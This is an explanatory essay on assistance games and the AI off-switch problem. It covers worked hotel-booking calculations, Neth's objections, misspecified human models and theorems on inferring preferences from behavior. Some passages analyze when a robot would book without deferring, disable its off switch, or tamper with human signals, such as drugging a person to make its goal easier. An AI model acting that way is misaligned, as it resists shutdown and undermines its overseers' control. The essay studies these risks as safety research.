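Deferring is worth 8 more to Alice than booking, because it avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking, and her average loss from a bad booking is 20.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot does worse by deferring than by deciding alone if the person might get the decision wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

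Designers can give a machine a reason to defer in other ways, such as rewarding it directly for accepting shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a game in which an AI learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, with the off-switch game as a special case. The incentive to defer in this game comes from the learned rewards, whereas in Russell's approach the robot defers because deferring serves the person.

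### When people make mistakes

Real people do not always act on their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

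Errors are easy to add to the hotel example. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. She then approves a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

(1 − e) × 0.6 × 30 − e × 0.4 × 20 = 18 − 26e

Booking without asking is still worth 10. Rob should therefore stop deferring when e is above 8/26, or about 31%.

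Rob cannot see e, however, and has to rely on a model of Alice. Mistakes in that model have these effects:

| Rob's estimate of e | True e | Rob's choice | Value of that choice | Value of the best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | Books without asking | 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 35% | Defers | 8.9 | 10 | 1.1 |

In the first row, Alice is a good judge of hotels, but Rob doesn't ask her because it wrongly expects her to be a poor one. Its goal is to serve her, it is properly uncertain about what she wants, and its arithmetic is correct. Only its human model is wrong. In the second row, Rob trusts Alice too much, which does less harm here, though the toddler example shows that too much trust is not always the less harmful mistake.

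The same calculation works for any belief about U. Let G be the expected gains from the action, counting bad outcomes as zero, and let L be the expected losses, counting good outcomes as zero. If acting is better than switching off, the robot should defer as long as

e < L / (G + L)

In the hotel example G is 18 and L is 8. A confident robot expects small losses, so it tolerates few human errors.

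People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favors deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this pattern with the Boltzmann model. If β is 0.1, Alice wrongly approves a hotel worth −5 to her 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only 2% of the time. She is wrong in about 14% of cases overall, and deferring is worth 16.5. If she were wrong 14% of the time whatever the stakes, deferring would be worth 14.4.

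They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The value of deferring, compared with the better of the two alternatives, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly this probability rises with U. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on how good the action is. The second term is the value that would be lost to overrides if they happened at random. An override is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done alone.

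In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, because a robot that disregards what it knows is bad at choosing what to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched a correct Bayesian calculation.

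The switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. The game also has only one round, so it doesn't cover the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot has learned almost everything it can and has little reason left to defer.

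### Neth's objections

Russell presents the off-switch result as a step toward "provably beneficial" AI. Neth, a philosopher, argues that the proof depends on assumptions that real machines and people may not satisfy.

One objection is that a machine might avoid learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected reward and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a machine sometimes avoids information because the evidence could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so real machines will at best approximate it. Neth shows that a machine that assigns some probability to updating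 incorrectly can do best by refusing free information.

This objection is weaker if Alice's decision takes effect automatically and she never makes a mistake. In that case, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so even a very cautious machine loses nothing by deferring. Neth notes that the aversion to learning matters when the robot hears Alice's answer and then makes its own choice.

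The other objection is that people give misleading answers. Alice might lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Neth uses the hotel example in which the booking is worth between −10 and 90 and Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. If the error rate is e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking when e is above about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough that Alice wants the hotel.

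Suppose e is 2% and Rob can listen to Alice's answer before deciding. If she says no, there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it would gain 45 on average if she does and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Listening does Rob no harm, but Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth agrees that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Russell and his colleagues turned to uncertain machines because designers could not write down the correct reward function, and a good prior may be just as hard to write down. Neth also doesn't think designers should program Rob to assume that people never mislead it, because many tasks require an accurate understanding of human psychology. One example is playing Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation and betrayal.

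Neth argues that even if machines rarely failed to defer, a single failure could be irreversible. In an example borrowed from Russell, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no reason to expect such failures to be rare, given how often people mislead others about their preferences.

The proof holds despite these objections, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated it for a person who decides without error and then analyzed mistakes separately. But Neth's argument counts against the broader claim in *If We Succeed* that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "nonnegative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off. Whether the robot has such an incentive depends on how often it expects people to be wrong and how much it thinks it could lose.

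Direct replies to Neth are hard to find. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the objections and describes CIRL as a standard solution to the problem of getting machines to shut down. It argues that when a catastrophe is possible, a request to shut down is evidence of danger, and many machines would then have reason to comply because ignoring the request risks something much worse. In the hotel example, if Rob gives a 1% chance to a disaster worth −1,000 and otherwise keeps the range of −10 to 90, the highest error rate at which it should still defer rises from 1.2% to about 21%. But this protection also depends on the prior, since the limit stays at 1.2% if Rob gives the disaster no probability.

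## The objection: the assumed human model has to be right

Neth's point about misleading answers is one case of a wider objection. A robot in an assistance game cannot see θ, so it has to infer it from what people do, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The objection runs as follows:

1. The robot learns about θ only from human actions.
2. An action can change the robot's belief only through P(a | θ), the human model.
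3. If the human model is wrong about which objectives make an action likely, the action can count as evidence for the wrong objective. More actions of the same kind then make the robot more confident of it.
4. The robot acts on this belief, so it works toward the wrong objective.
5. The designer therefore has to supply a human model that is right, or close enough.
6. This may be as hard as writing down the objective, which is the task the designer hoped to avoid.

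Russell accepts much of this. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he warns against concluding that the Go champion Lee Sedol wanted to lose because he lost to the program AlphaGo, and the same caution applies to the chess player's losing move. The dispute is over how much of the human model the designer must get right in advance, since a robot might learn the model from experience or do well enough with an imperfect one.

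*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* attributes the problem to two false assumptions: that people know their own values, and that they are either perfectly rational or irrational only in one specific, noisy way. Russell agrees that people don't fully know their preferences. He has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the human's policy is "not arbitrary or controllable", because biology, training and upbringing limit it.

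### What the designer still writes down

An assistance game spares the designer from choosing a single objective, but five other choices remain.

| The designer chooses | In the kitchen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The possible objectives | Coffee or tea | The person wants hot chocolate |
| The prior | 20% coffee, 80% tea | The person is a guest from a coffee-drinking household |
| The human model | Someone who wants tea goes to the coffee machine 10% of the time | Half asleep, they go there most mornings out of habit |
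| What counts as an action | Walking to the machine | The person stumbled in that direction |
| Whose actions count | Those of the person who got up | A child is playing with the buttons |

An objective left off the list has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell therefore limits one of the main results, that a robot solving an assistance game does people no harm on average, to priors that meet certain conditions, including one about which objectives have a probability above zero.

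The last row of the table matters whenever people disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the children's mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stay. A robot that treats her behavior as evidence of what she wants will stay, but it does so because its designer told it to serve her. If she wanted the children to go out on an ordinary Saturday and they wanted to stay in, the same instruction would make the robot follow her wishes over theirs. Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests among the open problems.

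### Misreading actions, information and plans

In a post about IRL with a wrong model, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a machine can misunderstand a person's actions, information or long-term plans.

A robot may be wrong about which actions were possible. If it assumes someone had an option that they did not have, it may infer that they preferred not to take it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed the cheaper, larger pack nearby. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper had bought something the robot assumed was unavailable, the robot could at least detect that its model was wrong, but this purchase gives it no sign of the error.

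Freedman and colleagues simulated a similar mistake on a grid with lava. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This small error gave the robot badly wrong beliefs about the reward. In the worst of their other tests, the robots' beliefs shifted strongly toward the opposite of the truth, although some kinds of error did no harm on average.

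What counts as an action can also be unclear. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in his mind. A machine that relies on a ready-made program to label actions in videos uses that program's label for the blow. It cannot learn a better one from the video, which doesn't show the pilot's thoughts.

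The human model can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. Suppose someone walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. If the model assumes they knew, the machine will infer another motive for the trip, such as a fondness for walks. Similarly, if the model assumes that people never forget their passwords, the machine may infer that someone who keeps resetting theirs enjoys doing so.

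Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A machine that assumes they enjoy boring tasks would predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A machine that correctly models their goal could reach 100%, but two small errors in its model of the plan would reduce that to 98%. A designer choosing by accuracy would then pick the machine that is wrong about what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, that machine would wrongly predict that the person would ignore it and continue the boring task.

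### Alice puts off her paper

Steinhardt and Evans tested one such mistake in a simulation. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or relax, at no cost. Finishing earns her a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The simulated Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

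They compared two human models. In the "optimal" model, Alice is rational apart from random noise. The other also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias toward immediate rewards that leads people to abandon their own plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

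After six days of waiting, the machine with the optimal model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper, meaning that R was too small to make the work worthwhile for her. The machine that allowed for discounting never assigned this a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the first machine's estimate of R returned almost to its starting point, because the machine now attributed all her behavior to noise. It had learned almost nothing in nine days, and an assistant acting on its day-six beliefs might have scheduled only leisure for the rest of Alice's week.

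A smaller version shows how the error grows. Suppose the robot thinks that people who care about a paper wait on 30% of days, and people who don't care wait on 70%. It starts out undecided about Alice. She cares, but she waits on eight of the first ten days. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 0.7/0.3, and each day of work multiplies them by 0.3/0.7:

(0.7 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.3 / 0.7)² = (7 / 3)⁶ ≈ 161

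The robot now puts the odds that Alice doesn't care at 161 to 1. After ten more days with the same pattern, the odds are about 26,000 to 1. A good prior would only delay this error. If the robot had started out 99% sure that she cares, the odds after 20 days would still be about 263 to 1 that she doesn't.

Now suppose the robot knows that nearly everyone puts off papers. People who care wait on 80% of days, and people who don't care wait on 95%. The same ten days then favor the hypothesis that she cares:

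(0.80 / 0.95)⁸ × (0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 4

Waiting is now only weak evidence that she doesn't care, while each day of work multiplies the odds that she does by four.

The 30% and 70% model did not include the true rate for people like Alice, which is 80%. Researchers call this *misspecification*, meaning that none of the model's hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the model, and 70% is closer to 80% than 30% is, so more data makes the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

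In a 2022 exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argued that an AI could be fully certain of a very bad objective only if its prior ruled out all the others. This is true of complete certainty, but Alice's robot gave the truth a prior probability of 50%, and within 20 days a wrong human model had reduced this to 0.004%.

### Irrational behavior can be informative

Alice's procrastination did not itself mislead the robot, since the 80% and 95% models learned from the same behavior. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. When the robot had a correct model of the person, it could learn more from seven of the eight than from perfectly rational behavior, at some strength of the bias and with enough data. The exception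 was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

In one test, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences changed lanes. A driver who planned well ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake by leaving the road if speed mattered enough to them, and merged normally if it didn't. This behavior was worse, but it revealed more about the driver's preferences. The robot typically assigned the true preferences a probability of about 50% with the short-sighted driver, compared with 25%, no better than a guess, with the far-sighted one.

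The results were very different when Chan and colleagues had the robot wrongly treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the usual assumption in this research. In some cases, the robot would have done better to ignore their behavior and keep its prior. For example, a person on a grid went for a nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. The robot inferred that the distant reward could not be much better. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model, which suggests that a rough account of human psychology can be useful.

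All of these people were simulated, because scoring a robot's guesses about real people would require knowing what those people actually want. Experimenters would have to infer this from behavior or statements, using a human model of their own. A mistake in that model could go unnoticed, which supports the objection.

Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judgment instead. In one example, a person eats at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model without temptation infers that they prefer donuts. The program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café but sometimes give in when they pass the donut shop. In a related experiment, 120 participants rated explanations for the behavior of someone who had previously gone to the café. The group that saw the person stop for donuts on the way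 there rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation, while the group that saw the person take a longer route to the café rated avoiding temptation highest. This supports the program as an account of how people interpret one another, though those interpretations may also be wrong.

### Christiano's "easy" problem

These examples involve limited data and simple models. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano removes such limits in his "easy goal inference problem". A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

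The difficulty appears when the machine is supposed to do better than the person. With a complete table of Lee Sedol's behavior, a machine could play every move that Lee would play, and would lose to AlphaGo just as he did. To play better on his behalf, it has to identify winning as his goal and some of his moves as mistakes, which the table doesn't mark. As Christiano puts it, a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Any improvement on the person's behavior comes from the model of human error, which determines what the machine keeps and what it discards.

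Christiano thinks existing methods work in narrow tasks such as Go, where everyone already knows the goal, and driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a messy mix of processes shaped by evolution, and it may not be clear what a "perfect" version of a person would do. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, Christiano's best guess is something like reproductive success, which people don't want machines to pursue for them.

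He still considers learning what users want and helping them get it a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now. His argument matters most for machines meant to make better decisions than any available expert.

### A belief about people or part of the goal?

AI systems will probably get better at predicting people. Whether this solves the problem depends on the role of the human model.

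The assumed human model may be a factual belief, such as a belief about how often people put off work they care about. The robot can discover that such a belief is wrong and change it. But the model may instead be part of what defines the robot's target, in which case the robot pursues whatever objective the formula produces from that model. If it learns that people who care about papers often procrastinate, it will predict Alice better, but the formula will still imply that she doesn't care. Similarly, the vacuum robot could learn how much its owner dislikes having dirt dumped on the floor and still be scored on dirt collected.

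Russell treats the human model as a factual matter. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he calls the effect of people's cognitive limits on their decisions "a matter of empirical psychology". He also considers whether the chess champion Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game but been so bad at losing that he kept playing excellent moves. Russell accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it makes the word "preference" meaningless. He instead assumes "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a richer assumption, that people make good use of limited time and mental resources, which could let a machine learn what people want even from plans that fail.

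If the human model is a factual belief, the robot can be uncertain about it and learn it together with θ. Suppose Alice's robot starts with equal confidence in the 30% and 70% model and the 80% and 95% model. Alice continues to wait on 80% of days. The table shows the probability each robot gives to the truth, that she cares:

| Days observed | Only the 30% and 70% model | Only the 80% and 95% model | Both models |
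|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 80% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 94% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Over 99.99% | 93% |

The robot with both models gradually learns which one predicts Alice better, and in this case better prediction leads it to the right objective.

It helps because neither model has people who don't care waiting on 80% of days. A third model could have people who care waiting on 95% of days and people who don't care waiting on 80%. This model would predict Alice's behavior exactly as well as the correct one but imply the opposite about her. If the robot also considers this model, it will end up at 50% however long it watches. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this kind of ambiguity is general and that favoring simpler explanations does not remove it.

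To reject the third model, the robot needs a *normative assumption* about which behavior expresses preferences and which is error. Minimal rationality is one such assumption. It seems safe in the case of the $1,000 bill, but harder cases are common. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may value smoking, or he may be in denial about its effects or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in many situations, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to reject it. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction and their sense of what others value, and this judgment is hard to turn into a formal rule. One proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought or expert advice. This is also a normative assumption,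 and Steinhardt and Evans say it remains hard to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

Russell is therefore right that much of the human model is ordinary psychology, which a machine can study and revise. But at least one part has to come from a source other than psychology, and that part helps determine what the machine counts as success.

Defining an AI's target by human signals also gives it a reason to tamper with them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, considers an AI that pursues one goal if a future signal is 1 and another if it is 2, and so has a reason to force the signal that gives it the easier goal. The standard assistance game avoids this by fixing θ before play begins, so drugging Alice cannot change what she wanted. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* argues that the problem can return if the robot assumes that people are rational.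 A person who acts differently after being drugged then looks like someone whose objective was always "one thing if drugged, another if not", and the robot can drug her or not depending on which is easier to satisfy. The argument requires objectives that depend on past events, which goes beyond the 2016 definition of the game.

### Has the problem only moved up a level?

Astral Codex Ten uses the objection to criticize the whole approach, which it says moves the problem "up a meta-level". Designers wanted to avoid having to write down human preferences correctly on the first try, but now they have to get the rules for discovering those preferences right on the first try.

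Russell replied with a comparison. Someone asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number could instead write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Nobody would say that this only moves the problem up a level. If it did, he wrote, so would all of computer science, and the field would never have made progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of assistance games, partly agreed. He wrote that learning preferences instead of coding them by hand is progress toward an AI that could safely act on its own. He also thought a rule that correctly learned all human preferences could almost certainly be written as a much shorter program than the preferences themselves, because the complexity would come from the people the AI observes. But he denied that anyone knows such a rule, or that it must fit in twenty lines of code. He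 also argued that having an AI learn preferences does nothing to make it accept shutdown if its rule for learning them is wrong.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2017. He wrote that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule even for limited tasks, such as using nanotechnology to make one strawberry and then stopping, with few side effects. He also saw no workable way for an AI to learn the rule, because the AI would need a further rule for recognizing a good one and would still rely on human signals that are fallible and open to tampering.

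The square-root comparison supports both sides. A standard method for finding the square root of N starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with (x + N/x) / 2. The rule takes one line and works for every positive number, so moving up a level saves a great deal of work. But suppose the programmer types 3 instead of 2. For N = 100, the method settles on 7.07 instead of 10, and running it longer only gives more digits of the wrong answer. Alice's robot had the same fault, because each week of data made it more confident in a wrong conclusion.

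With square roots, the mistake is easy to catch, because 7.07 squared is about 50, not 100. "Square root" has a definition that doesn't depend on the algorithm, which also makes Russell's proof of correctness possible. People can sometimes check a machine's conclusions about them in a similar way, as when a robot brings tea to someone who wanted coffee. But the robot also has to use a human model to interpret their complaint. If people object to a plan for a city or a company, the same model determines whether the robot treats the objection as a correction or as another human mistake.

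## Whether the human model can be learned from behavior

Alice's robot found the right answer once it could choose between two models of how people put off work. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that a robot that considers every possible human model can't learn both the right model and the objective from behavior without some further assumption, even if it knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

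### Any goal fits any behavior

A person can be described by a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, written p(R), and represents all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. It plays the same role as the human model P(action | θ), except that the policy it produces picks a single action in each situation instead of giving each action a probability.

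The robot has to work out p and R, but it observes only p(R). Mindermann and Armstrong let it know this policy completely, as Christiano does in his "easy" problem, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. They call a pair (p, R) compatible if p(R) is the person's actual policy. Their first theorem implies that behavior never rules out a reward function:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

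For the proof, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. In the kitchen example, this planner describes someone who would walk to the coffee machine no matter what they wanted to drink.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. If the robot doesn't know the planner, the likelihood of a policy is an average over all planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

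The robot needs a prior over planners, P(p), before it can treat behavior as evidence about R. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

A planner that ignores every reward is easy to dismiss as bad psychology. A more troublesome rival is the mirror image of the sensible explanation. Suppose a person can either go to the coffee machine or fill the kettle, and always goes to the machine:

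| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational coffee drinker | 1 | −1 | Highest reward | Go to the machine |
| Anti-rational tea drinker | −1 | 1 | Lowest reward | Go to the machine |
| Person with no preference | 0 | 0 | Always the machine | Go to the machine |

A robot that believes the person is a rational coffee drinker makes coffee, while one that believes the person is an anti-rational tea drinker makes tea. Anyone's behavior can be explained in two opposite ways like this. Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy.

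The two explanations still fit equally well if the person makes random errors. In the Boltzmann formula, this person's choice depends only on β times the reward, so changing the sign of both β and the reward gives the same probabilities. The condition β ≥ 0 is the reason a robot using that formula infers that people like what they choose.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that a robot can do little to act safely if it cannot rule out any reward function. For every policy it might follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

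Reversed rewards explain why. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap D between its best and worst policies. Whatever the robot does earns some total V under R, so

regret under R = best − V

regret under −R = V − worst

These add up to D, so at least one of them is at least D/2. In the kitchen, D is 2. A robot that makes coffee has a regret of 0 if the person wants coffee and 2 if they want tea. A robot that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less. This result is for the worst case. A robot with good reason to think people are not anti-rational can expect to do much better, but it cannot get that reason from behavior alone.

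### Why more observation does not help

IRL has a milder ambiguity even when the robot knows exactly how people plan. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result: behavior in one environment determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number h(s) for each state. The reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same behavior as r for any choice of h. It pays the person for entering a state with a high h and charges them for leaving it. Over a whole plan the payments cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the person started.

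Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof of this in its survey of IRL and the methods economists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices.

Observing the coffee drinker and the anti-rational tea drinker in a new environment does not distinguish them. If the coffee machine moves upstairs, both climb the stairs to get coffee, the coffee drinker because it is their favorite drink and the tea drinker because it is their least favorite.

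### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

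- The planner ignores rewards and follows the policy, and every action has a reward of 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Whatever the person does has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Whatever the person does has a reward of −1, and everything else has a reward of 0.

None of these is useful to an assistant. For example, if people get a reward of 1 for whatever they do, then Lee Sedol wanted to play exactly the moves that lost to AlphaGo. Economists have a similar problem. Rawat and Rust note that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits behavior perfectly but can give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

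The degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so it cannot be much more complex than the policy. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible pair and its sign-reversed version have similar complexity.

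Mindermann and Armstrong prove all of this for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these instructions are short. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the whole program for the sensible pair is a single 0.

They conjecture, and argue informally, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair is one that agrees with human judgments about which behavior is error, so it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people would pay, but not how much of the price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so a sensible pair contains information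 about whose judgment it reflects. Finally, thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but they do not prove it. Disagreement shows that there are many candidates, but each could still be simple. Yudkowsky guesses, to the contrary, that a correct rule for learning preferences would be a fairly short program. If that rule needed only behavior as input, applying it to the policy would produce a sensible pair with little added complexity. The robot would still need a reason to choose this rule over the equally short ones that produce degenerate pairs.

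The formal result about mirror images also allows small differences in program length, in either direction, between an explanation and its mirror image. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits, which is tiny for a program, changes the odds by a factor of about a million. But any such advantage would come from the details of the programming language, not from anything about the person.

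Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time does not exclude a planner that just follows the policy, because that planner runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not exclude degenerate explanations either, because one can meet this requirement by ignoring rewards in some situations and rewarding whatever the person does in the others.

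### What one assumption can do

The theorems rule out learning a human model from behavior and simplicity alone. They do not show how much a designer must add. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal normative assumptions will be enough, and point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes and often agree. The theorems also apply to people, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

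Alice's robot could not tell whether people who care about a paper wait on 80% of days or on 95%, but an assumption about what people want can help it find out. Suppose it now watches people who will receive $1,000 for handing in a short form, and assumes that they all want the money. They wait on 80% of days. By the same calculation as before, the odds in favor of the 80% model are about 4 to 1 after ten days and about 1,000 to 1 after 50. The robot can then return to Alice and treat her working days as evidence that she cares. This depends on the people it watched all wanting the money, and on people putting off papers in the same way as paid forms.

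Economists make similar assumptions openly. They want to infer people's rewards, their beliefs about what their actions will cause, and how much they discount the future. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities, while the beliefs alone can contain 270. Rawat and Rust describe several ways to fill the gap:

- "Rational expectations" assumes that people's beliefs match the real probabilities.
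- In a study of professional tennis, researchers took the reward as given, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They could then infer what players believed about the effect of serving in each direction.
- Another method fixes the reward of one action in each state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, researchers assumed that quitting was worth zero.

Rawat and Rust warn that setting one action's reward to the wrong value gives wrong estimates even when the model fits behavior perfectly. They also cite work from 2024 that infers both rewards and discount factors by comparing experts who plan over different lengths of time. This works because the researchers already know how the experts' rewards and discount factors determine their choices.

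Such assumptions can be good enough for practical use. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn which routes travelers prefer, and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Choosing a route is the kind of task where Christiano expects simple human models to work.

### Learning people's errors from tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tested this approach on people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The goal was known, but players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers assumed that players acted almost optimally given their beliefs, and used a program to search for the game physics that would explain their moves. The program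 found physics with a slower game speed than the actual game's.

The program then used these beliefs to compute where the player expected each move to take the spacecraft, and fired whichever thruster would best take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

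Reddy and colleagues could not check the inferred beliefs directly, because nobody knows exactly what the players believed, but the assistance worked, which is good indirect evidence that the inferences were accurate. They also explain that the method needs several tasks because, with only one, the program could infer that the player thinks every action leads straight to the goal. In a separate simulation, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from known rewards.

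False beliefs are only one kind of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner without specifying the bias in advance. For example, a biased student might expect a paper to take two weeks, start it a month early, and still miss the deadline.

The simulated people moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of person planned perfectly. Five others were biased: two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making 12 kinds in total. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and its rewards as input and producing a policy. The robot had 8,000 policies to learn from.

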